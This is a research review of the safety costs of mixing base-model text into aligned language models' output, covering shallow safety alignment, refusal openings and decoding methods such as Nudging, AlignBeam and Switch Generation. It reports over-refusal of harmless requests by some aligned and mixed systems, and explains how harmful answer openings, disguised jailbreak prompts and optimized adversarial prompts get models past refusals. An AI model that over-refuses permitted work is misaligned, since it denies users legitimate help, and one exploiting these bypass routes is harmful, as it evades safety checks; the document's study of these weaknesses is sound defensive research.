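# Safety and quality costs of letting base-model text back into a language model's output

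## What alignment training suppresses and how base-model text returns

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Most chatbots run on aligned models. The further training makes a model safer and better at following instructions, but it also makes its answers to any one prompt much alike, so someone who asks for ten story ideas may get ten versions of the same idea. One remedy is mixed decoding, in which a base model and an aligned model produce a single answer together. Other schemes let the base model write a draft or a batch of candidates. All of these methods may bring back insults, dangerous instructions and invented facts along with the variety, because the base model never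 had the training that suppresses them.

### How a base model produces text

Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities at each step:

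P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures this as a tree in which every node is a piece of text and every branch is a possible next token. The tree includes both refusals and gibberish. Training moves probability from some branches to others, which usually makes an unwanted answer rare but not impossible. Early words matter so much because each opening leads into its own subtree, which contains everything the model can produce afterwards.

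The program can adjust the probabilities before it picks a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 2 these become roughly 52%, 28% and 20%, and at 0.5 they become 91%, 7% and 2%. Raising the temperature can make the output more varied, but it makes unlikely tokens more probable whether they are good or bad, and Rios-Sialer cites work in which it added more incoherence than novelty.

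A base model only continues text. If the prompt is a question, a plausible continuation might be an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common on web pages.

### What the further training changes

Alignment usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. Then, in preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely.

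The two stages can have quite different effects. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested a family of open models from Swiss public institutions after each stage and reported the results in *Apertus 1.5*. The 8-billion-parameter model satisfied 80.2% of prompts on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, after instruction tuning, and 90.0% when training was finished. Refusals rose far more abruptly. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound harmful but mostly are not, the model refused 3.6% after instruction tuning, 7.6% after a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and 79.0% after preference training. Some of those prompts do deserve a refusal, so the individual rates are hard to interpret, but the trend suggests that nearly all of this model's reluctance came from preference training.

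Preference training is also a plausible cause of the lost variety. The standard objective favors answers with a high reward *r* and penalizes the model, with weight *β*, for drifting from the model it started as. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two holiday destinations start out equally likely but their rewards differ by 0.2. With *β* at 0.1, the preferred one ends up about seven times as likely as the other. A small and perhaps accidental preference becomes a nearly fixed answer, and the same thing happens at many points in a text.

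Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff between diversity and quality in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, which introduces a word-by-word switching method called BACo. They took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and drew ten answers to each from Llama-3-8B and ten from its aligned version. They grouped answers that meant the same thing and scored each answer's quality with a separate reward model. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct answers out of ten with a mean reward of 1.28, while the aligned model averaged 2.58 with a mean reward of 7.62.

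An off-topic answer also counts as distinct, so some of the base model's variety may just be different kinds of failure. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model produces three times as many ideas, and neither number measures safety.

### Five suppressed behaviours and how researchers score them

Toxic text is insulting, profane, threatening or hateful. To measure toxicity, researchers usually give the model sentence openings from a collection such as RealToxicityPrompts and run the continuations through Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines the toxicity rate as the share of continuations that score 0.5 or more.

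An unsafe completion is an answer that gives harmful content instead of refusing or redirecting. Benchmarks such as HarmBench send the model harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests the model complied with, as judged by a classifier. These benchmarks work poorly for base models, which are not trained to answer requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) therefore introduced a test of whether a base model will complete unsafe text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same test, then measures the models again after instruction tuning.

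A missing refusal is an answer to a request the model should have declined. DoNotAnswer measures how often a model declines prompts that call for refusal, while OR-Bench measures the opposite fault, over-refusal. A missing refusal is not necessarily toxic. Polite instructions for making a poison, for example, are unsafe but not toxic. Nor is it necessarily harmful, since a base model might respond to the same request with a rambling forum post. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), extra fine-tuning made a Llama model fulfil more of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test, but the average toxicity of its answers did not change as much.

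A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the given source. The Apertus 1.5 evaluation measures hallucination with three parts of the HalluLens benchmark: how often the model hallucinates when answering precise factual questions, the precision of its longer texts, and how often it abstains when a question is nonsensical.

Ignored instructions are the easiest fault to score when a short program can check whether the model complied. IFEval uses instructions of this kind, such as word limits. For instructions a program can't check, benchmarks like AlpacaEval have a judge model compare the tested model's answer with another answer, and report how often the tested model wins, corrected for length.

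Apart from IFEval, most of these scores come from another model acting as judge, and a judge's accuracy can vary widely by task. Xu and colleagues tested candidate judges on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a judge ranks the better answer above one or more worse ones. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, did so 94.7% of the time on safety but only 43.1% of the time on precise instruction following. On a second benchmark, it scored 88.5% on the easy part and 67.9% on the hard part, which tests whether style can distract a judge from substance. Such a judge may underrate base-model text, which tends to be less polished than aligned text whatever its content. The order of the options can also affect a judge's choice. In one group of tests in *CogBias* (2026), between 30% and 66% of three models' choices depended on it.

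Human evaluation would help, but it costs money. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a multilingual European model family, acknowledges that its red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) relied too heavily on automatic scoring because there was no budget for human evaluation.

The safety average in *Olmo 3* (2025) combines refusal rates with accuracy on a test of social bias and the error rate on WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge, so a model that knows less biology would score as safer. When base-model text is mixed into the output, different faults may return at different rates, and a single average could hide those differences.

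### How far apart base and aligned models are

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) both found aligned models less toxic than their base models, though InstructGPT was less toxic only when the prompt asked for respectful output. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people tried to get models to give harmful answers. Among the models tested, plain language models were about equally easy to attack at every size, whereas models with preference training were harder to attack the larger they were. Prompting a plain model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not make it significantly harder to attack.

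Two more recent comparisons include figures. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave ordinary and toxic prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and scored the output with Perspective. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts unsafe answers from twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers released the base and each later training stage. Its two main aligned branches are Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons at length first.

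| Model and test | Source | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity, ordinary prompts | Zhang and colleagues | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity, toxic prompts | Zhang and colleagues | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, toxicity, ordinary prompts | Zhang and colleagues | 21.7% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B, toxicity, toxic prompts | Zhang and colleagues | 99.5% | 79.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* | 39.0% | 3.9% (Instruct), 7.6% (Think) |
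| OLMo 3 7B, unsafe answers, AILuminate | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* | 35.4% | 9.8% (Instruct), 15.3% (Think) |

Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity percentage as an average score, but that cannot be right, because the Llama base model's average would then be 0.99, above its highest expected score of 0.84. The percentage is more likely the share of prompts that drew a toxic output. The direction of the effect is still believable. In Llama, alignment cuts toxicity about eightfold on ordinary prompts but only by about a third on toxic ones. The aligned model therefore produces a good deal of toxic text on toxic prompts even before any base-model text is added.

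The OLMo 3 comparison is better evidence because it follows one model through its own training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Some of its other answers were real refusals, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that base models decline some harmful instructions too, and some were probably failures to answer. More training did not always make the model safer. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and both finished models had higher unsafe rates than the Instruct branch had after instruction tuning. One version, trained for general tasks by reinforcement learning directly from the base, was less safe than the base on both tests. The versions differ in their data as well as their methods, so the comparison cannot show which caused the differences in safety.

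These rates are for single answers, but people who want variety draw many. If failures were random, ten answers from OLMo 3 Instruct to a harmful SORRY-Bench request would include at least one unsafe answer about a third of the time (1 − 0.961¹⁰). The real figure should be lower, because failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, but it would not be zero. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* records one model that rebuked the user and refused on one try, then made racist remarks about international students on another try at the same prompt.

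Base models also vary widely in safety. On the completion test from *Safety Pretraining*, a standard base model had an attack success rate of 44%, against 11% for one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. On the same prompts, the standard base model in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) scored only 9.89%, and a version trained to reflect on safety during pretraining scored 1.01%. The choice of base model therefore affects how much risk comes with the base text, and one model's attack success rate is a poor guide to another's.

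### Four ways base text returns

Mixing is possible at all because the two models agree on most next tokens. Wang and colleagues cite work which finds that the disagreements often fall on matters of style, such as formatting and function words. Two of the four methods work at this level, and one formula covers both:

P(next token) = w × P_base(next token) + (1 − w) × P_aligned(next token)

With averaged predictions, *w* stays at a fraction such as 0.5, and the program samples from the blend. The aligned model can make a harmful token less likely but cannot rule it out. If the base model gives a token a probability of 40% and the aligned model gives it 0%, an even blend still gives it 20%.

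In alternation, *w* is either 0 or 1 at each step, and a router (a rule or a small model) decides whether the base model or the aligned model writes the next piece. The aligned model fully controls its own turns and can steer away from earlier text, but it doesn't control what the base model writes, and that text stays in the answer.

The other two methods work on whole texts. A base model can write a complete draft, which an aligned model, the refiner, then rewrites. The refiner controls every word the user sees and can refuse, but it does not control the draft it starts from. A false claim or a dangerous detail therefore reaches the user if the refiner fails to recognise it or keeps it to stay faithful to the draft.

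Finally, a base model can write several complete answers, and a filter (a classifier that blocks text it labels unsafe) can reject some of them. An aligned model used as the filter can accept or reject an answer but cannot fix it. If it rejects every answer, the user gets a stock refusal or nothing.

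## How far a few aligned tokens keep a base model safe

Mixed decoding would be much less risky if a few words from the aligned model were enough to keep a whole answer safe. There is good evidence for part of this idea. Aligned models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, and a base model that starts from a refusal phrase usually goes on refusing. But most of the evidence comes from prompts that openly ask for something harmful. When researchers also tried disguised requests, most of the benefit disappeared.

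### Where the two models' predictions differ

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their aligned versions. They used a copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo stripped of its safety training to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harm. At each token of an answer, they gave each base model and its aligned version the request and the answer so far, then compared their predictions for the next token.

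Their measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln( P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. *D* is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal word 96% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. If we treat all other tokens as one, *D* is about 2.0. If the aligned model later gives a token a probability of 55% and the base model gives it 50%, *D* is about 0.005.

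In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's next-word predictions were much like the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Some of this convergence is unrelated to safety. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had found the same decline on 1,000 varied instructions. On average, 77.7% of the tokens that Llama-2's aligned 7B version chose were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Besides stylistic words, the tokens that changed included "sorry", "cannot" and "However", which steer an answer away from harm. An average over many tokens is also indirect evidence, because a single word can reverse an answer. Changing the opening and seeing how the rest of the answer changes is more informative.

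### Starting a base model's answer with a refusal

Aligned models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models write the rest. GPT-4-Turbo then rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

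| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests, so the longest opening made the base models about as safe as the aligned ones on this test. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined to do, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text.

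"I apologize" alone was much less reliable, presumably because people often apologize and then help anyway. This matters for methods in which the aligned model is only sure to write a small part of the answer. In BACo, the word-by-word switching method from the previous section, that part is the first token, which is shorter than any opening in the table.

I would not read the lowest rates as a forecast for mixed decoding in general.

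The experiment did not count answers that the judge scored 4, and at each step it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. Anyone mixing models for variety would sample from a wider range. The experiment also supplied a refusal for every request, so the base model never had to decide which requests to refuse. In a mixed system, the aligned model must first make that decision correctly.

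In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. A weak penalty on every token only lowered the rate to 86.2%. When they kept the weak penalty on later tokens but strengthened it on the first five, the rate fell to 4.6%. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements that the model's refusals depend on the opening tokens.

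### Why the opening decides so much

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation | harmful opening)

Suppose a base model starts its answer harmfully 60% of the time and continues harmfully in 90% of those cases, so that 54% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts harmful openings to 1% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.9%. The model looks safe in ordinary testing, but given a harmful opening, it would still continue harmfully as often as before.

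Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse anywhere but at the start of an answer. In instruction tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes half of a dangerous answer and then refuses to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never come up to be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to autoregressive consistency, roughly a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written.

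Which model writes first therefore matters a great deal. If the aligned model opens with a refusal, the base model tends to stay consistent with it, which helps keep the rest of the answer safe. The same tendency makes an aligned model more likely to continue harmful text that a base model began. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% of the time when it contained 40. For the same reason, users who control how an answer opens can undo refusals.

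### Training a model to recover

If models fail because they never see a refusal in the middle of an answer, developers can train them on examples. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately, as usual. In the other half, they cut the harmful answer off after 1 to 100 tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text switches abruptly from harmful instructions to "I cannot fulfill your request", which is the behavior they wanted. They also trained the model on its own answers to harmless requests to keep it useful.

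After this training, the model produced harmful answers 2.8% of the time following five harmful tokens, and 4.5% following 40. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a judge-scored test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training was less effective against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to defeat the model. Those prompts still succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama-2's original training data, so they added recovery training to a finished model. They expect it would work better if it were built in from the start.

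Later work has also extended safety deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the method suppressed the tokens between positions 20 and 100 an average of 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that aligned models carry internal signals of harm even late in an answer. These signals are hard to detect in the answer's own tokens but become clear when a program inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

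All of these methods change or use the aligned model, which limits how much they help with mixed decoding. A base model has no recovery training, so an answer that goes wrong while the base model is generating can recover only if the aligned model takes over again soon enough.

Not every aligned model decides how to respond in its first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to answer. The difference between the model's safe and unsafe versions is spread across the assessment and peaks near the word that states the decision. If a mixing rule used such a model for only the first few tokens, the base model would take over before the decision was made.

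### Nudging: help only when the base model is unsure

In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose the aligned words by hand. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, automated the choice. In their method, a large base model writes most of the answer and a small aligned model supplies a word wherever the base model is uncertain. They had noticed that base models tend to be unsure in exactly the places where their aligned versions would write something else. For each new piece of text, the algorithm works as follows:

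1. The base model predicts the next token from the request and the answer so far.
2. If its most likely token has a probability at or above a threshold, the program adds a token from the base model and returns to step 1.
3. If the probability is below the threshold, the small aligned model continues the answer for up to 16 tokens.
4. If that continuation reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps all of it and stops.
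5. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word, discards the rest and returns to step 1.

The program keeps a whole word because the base model can turn a fragment into a different word. For example, when the aligned model contributed only the token "Sure", Llama-2's base model tended to continue it as "Surely", and the answers got worse.

The aligned model supplies a small share of the text. Fei and colleagues tested three pairs of models on just-eval-instruct, a collection of instructions that Lin and colleagues assembled. A 7B aligned model supplied 15.7% of the tokens when paired with Llama-2-70B, a 2B one supplied 5.5% with Gemma-2-27B, and a 1B one supplied 17.9% with OLMo-7B. Many of these tokens come at the start of an answer, because base models are usually uncertain about how to begin. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that aligned tokens help most there.

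Part of just-eval-instruct tests safety, mostly with plainly worded harmful requests. For these tests, Fei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and at 0.5 for OLMo. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions) to 5 (does not go along with the malicious intent). Fei and colleagues chart the safety scores and report that nudging made the base models much safer, and that the nudged models performed on par with aligned ones.

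The comparison with aligned models is the important one, since almost anything would look safe beside a base model. But an average score on a five-point scale can hide rare failures. A model that gave dangerous instructions in response to five requests out of 100 and refused the rest perfectly would still average 4.8. Fei and colleagues also used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token, so each request had a single fixed answer. Their result doesn't show how often an unsafe answer would appear if the model sampled ten answers to the same request.

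The rule also has a gap, because the aligned model supplies tokens only when the base model is uncertain, whether or not the text is dangerous. If the base model had memorized a dangerous procedure, it could generate it with high confidence, and the aligned model would not intervene. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies entirely on the base model's uncertainty, and suggest adding other rules or using information from the aligned model.

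Nudging can damage the answer in other ways. One test prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with the letter Y. Gemma-2-27B's base model made a repetitive but recognizable attempt. With nudging, a single word from the aligned model led the base model to produce the familiar phrase "You are a helpful assistant", which ignores the instruction almost completely.

The method may also suit older models better than newer ones. When Fei and colleagues tried it with Llama-3-70B, the nudged base model often did worse than the small aligned model alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 8B aligned model scored 73.3% and the nudged 70B base model 68.5%. The researchers attribute this to Llama 3's more extensive training after pretraining, which taught the small model real skills in math and reasoning. When a model learns more after pretraining, a few aligned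 tokens can replace less of that learning, and the same could be true of safety.

### Base models that refuse without an aligned partner

These methods work partly because base models already refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their aligned versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Strengthening an internal pattern of activity linked to refusal made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests.

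The base models may refuse harmful requests because their training data was not purely human text. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their data may include its refusals. Commenters on the post said that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen 1.5's successor included synthetic text and instructions. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Prompt format also matters. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain "User" and "Assistant" format, and 100% after an introduction that described the assistant as helpful and polite. This may be because a refusal is a likely continuation of text about a polite assistant.

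The figures should be read with some care, because the researchers mostly counted answers that began with a stock refusal phrase. This method misses unusually worded refusals and can count answers that apologize and then comply as refusals. The researchers also warn against relying on the exact rates, which can change with small edits to the prompt.

Examples in the prompt can improve safety even more than a description. Lin and colleagues' URIAL method leaves the base model unchanged and places a system prompt and three fixed example conversations, one of them about safety, before the user's request. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) tested URIAL's examples on sets of 100 safety prompts. In each of three tests, 98 to 100 answers received the top safety score of 5, and the averages ranged from 4.95 to 5.00. In one comparison, replacing the examples with ones written by GPT-4 lowered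 the safety average by 1.11 points. The researchers suspect that the apologetic opening of URIAL's safety example prompts the refusals, but the GPT-4 version also opened with regret, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A model can reach such high scores more easily if it refuses too much. When Fei and colleagues tried URIAL's prompt on OLMo-7B, the model treated harmless questions as unsafe and scored zero on a task that asks whether a coin ends up heads or tails. The prompt's effect may also fade over a conversation. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that base models with URIAL's prompt did significantly worse than instruction-tuned models on the second turn, though that comparison measured general quality, not safety.

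### Plain requests, disguised requests and harmless ones

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides the most useful check on the optimistic reading because it tests one method on both plain and adversarial prompts. The method produces three drafts of an answer. For the first six steps of each draft, it averages the predictions of a base model and a small aligned model with equal weight. The base model then finishes each draft alone, and a judge model picks the safest. The researchers work at Lexsi Labs, which developed the method, so they were evaluating their own product.

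The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the aligned model. In the refusal columns, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase. The other two columns give the share of answers that each benchmark's own judge accepted. Most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are direct requests for harmful content, while WildJailbreak prompts disguise the request in longer, adversarial text.

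| Benchmark | Refusals, base alone | Refusals, with AlignBeam | Accepted by judge, base alone | Accepted by judge, with AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 94.4% | 52.5% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench, standard part | 15.0% | 79.6% | 49.1% | 91.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | 10.9% | 61.4% | 34.9% | 74.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 13.3% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 30.1% |

On plain requests, the results support Qi and colleagues. In a separate run that gave the aligned model more weight, three mixed steps were enough to bring refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%. Starting every answer with a fixed opening did slightly better than the full method, with 97.7% on AdvBench and 82.0% on HarmBench. The base model's safety is easy to overrate, because the judge accepted about half of its answers on these two benchmarks as safe, although the model refused only about one request in six. Chawla and colleagues attribute most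 of the difference to text that was too incoherent or repetitive to be harmful.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from alignment. Replacing the aligned Qwen model with its base version preserved about half of the gain. The paper attributes this to the use of several drafts, but removing the judge and keeping only one draft did not reduce refusals. A likelier reason is that Qwen's base models already refuse often. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own.

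After six mixed steps, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a math model with no safety training, would open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues had to extend the mixing to 20 steps for this model, and its refusal rate on AdvBench was still only 80.6%.

Llama-3.1-8B also refused harmless requests more often. Its refusal rate rose from 10% to 26% on 100 such prompts from JailbreakBench, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, which contains prompts that merely sound dangerous. XSTest also includes requests that deserve a refusal, so the second increase overstates the problem if it counts those. None of the experiments with Nudging, AlignBeam or fixed openings measured how often the base model's part of an answer turned toxic when the user had asked for something innocent, such as a story. This is a serious omission because people would mostly use mixed decoding for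 requests like that.

On WildJailbreak, the aligned model's help made little difference. The judge still rejected about 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and for a base model fine-tuned on financial text, the share it accepted fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. Even Qwen3-8B-Base, which refused nearly everything on AdvBench, refused only 16.1% of these prompts alone and 20.9% with help. Chawla and colleagues point out that the mixing covers only the first few tokens, so it can miss harm that appears later. The small aligned model may also have failed to recognize the disguised requests as harmful, and so not have refused them itself. Checking its own refusal rate on the same prompts would help separate these explanations. The prompts were fixed in advance and no longer than 200 tokens, and each conversation had a single turn. An attacker who could study the system and adjust the prompt would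 probably do better.

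## Averaging, merging and switching compared on the same tasks

Nudging and AlignBeam each use one way of mixing a base model with an aligned model, but their developers tested them on different prompts, so their results can't show which way loses the fewest refusals. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods directly in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*. They combined the same three models by averaging predictions, merging weights, exchanging drafts and taking turns, then scored every combination on 18 datasets, one of which tests whether a model declines requests that it should decline. Averaging lost most of the aligned model's ability to do this, while taking turns scored higher than any of the three models alone. However, the aligned model always wrote the opening and the scoring only checked for the wording of a refusal, so the higher score may overstate how safe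 taking turns is.

### The models and the tasks

The three models are successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training project from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning turned it into the second model, and preference training and reinforcement learning turned the second into the aligned one. They share an architecture and a vocabulary, so a program can average their predictions token by token or average their weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each model produces.

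CocoNot, the dataset that bears on safety, contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are harmful, while others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask for something a language model can't do, such as taking a photograph. Feng and colleagues scored the answers with a regular expression, a text pattern that matches typical wording for declining. The score therefore measures only how often the model used such wording. An answer can match and still include harmful content, and a rambling or broken answer can fail to match without being dangerous.

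Four of the other datasets are useful for comparison. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and GSM8K contains math problems. TruthfulQA, used here in multiple-choice form, contains questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. AbstainQA measures how often a model is right to answer or abstain.

### How each method combines the models

The simplest methods choose one model to write the whole answer. In prompt routing, the aligned model reads the request and picks which model will answer, while RouteLLM uses a trained classifier to pick. In the two text-based methods, collaboration and debate, the models exchange written answers or comments before the system gives a final response.

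Logit merging and proxy tuning work on each token's logit, the raw score that a model gives the token before the program converts scores into probabilities. Logit merging gives each of the three models a weight of one third. Proxy tuning takes the best model's scores and adds the difference between the best and the worst:

proxy score = best + (best − worst)

If the base model is the worst of the three, this formula pushes the output away from it.

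Weight merging combines several models into one before any text is generated. "Greedy soup" starts with the model that does best on practice questions, then averages in the others one at a time, keeping each addition only if the practice score improves. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the changes that training made to the weights, then combines the rest according to whether the models agree on the direction of each change.

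Feng and colleagues' own method is Switch Generation, in which the models take turns. A router, which they call a switcher, decides who writes next. The switcher is itself a language model, and it learns from trial runs:

1. The program builds part of an answer to a training prompt, choosing a model at random for each segment. It stops somewhere between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
2. Each of the three models adds one segment to its own copy of the partial answer.
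3. The program completes each copy 32 times, again choosing models at random, and scores the finished answers with the dataset's own measure.
4. The switcher learns to name the model whose segment led to the highest average score.

In symbols, the value of choosing model *i* at that point is

sᵢ = (1/32) × Σ score(finished answer *j* after model *i*'s segment)

where the sum runs over the 32 completions. When the system answers a real request, the switcher reads the request and the answer so far, with labels that show which model wrote what. It gives each model a probability, the program draws one, and that model writes a patch of 50 tokens. The aligned model always writes the first and last patches. Feng and colleagues trained one version of the switcher on all their tasks together and a separate version for each task.

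### What happened to refusals

The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better in every column. For Switch Generation, it shows the better of the two versions.

| Method | CocoNot | Alpaca | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | AbstainQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 11.9 | 14.5 | 27.2 | 10.4 | 62.9 |
| Instruction-tuned model alone | 64.0 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 30.6 | 49.4 |
| Aligned model alone | 53.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 29.0 | 44.4 |
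| Prompt routing | 43.6 | 42.9 | 48.1 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| RouteLLM | 57.6 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 34.4 | 58.4 |
| Text collaboration | 41.8 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 28.7 |
| Text debate | 40.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 16.9 | 30.9 |
| Logit merge | 16.7 | 28.5 | 38.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Proxy tuning | 7.3 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| Greedy soup | 66.0 | 54.9 | 58.1 | 33.1 | 60.7 |
| Switch Generation | over 66.0 | under 57.5 | at least 59.6 | 39.2 | 74.2 |

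Logit merging hurt refusals far more than math. The aligned model beats the base model by 29.6 points on GSM8K, and the merge kept about 38% of that gain. It kept about 32% of the gain on Alpaca but only 12% on CocoNot. The scales differ, so these shares are only a rough guide, but the gap is large. It is also surprising, because two of the three merged models were instruction-tuned, and each declined more than half of the CocoNot requests on its own.

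Part of the logit merge's loss on CocoNot may come from malformed output rather than weaker safety. The merge scored below all three of its component models on 8 of the 18 datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, it scored 1.5, which is worse than guessing, probably because its output was malformed. A malformed answer to a CocoNot request would count as a failure to decline.

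*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a companion library from some of the same researchers, tested 26 ways of combining models, including a version of prediction averaging. One group of models it tested contained three models fine-tuned on different parts of the Tulu 3 data and no base model. Averaging lowered the group's safety score only from 0.586, for the best single model, to 0.563, while its math score fell from 0.774 to 0.587. So averaging doesn't always harm refusals most, and the base model is a plausible reason why it did in the earlier experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the *MoCo* safety score is the mean of CocoNot and TruthfulQA, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other, and because the researchers averaged probabilities instead of raw scores.

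Exchanging drafts also reduced refusals. Text collaboration and debate both scored more than 10 points below the aligned model on CocoNot. Prompt routing did little better, although it only has to choose a model. It scored 43.6, about what it would have scored by sending 23% of the requests to the base model and the rest to the aligned one. The true split is probably different because the router could also pick the instruction-tuned model, but a router can lose many refusals without being wrong very often.

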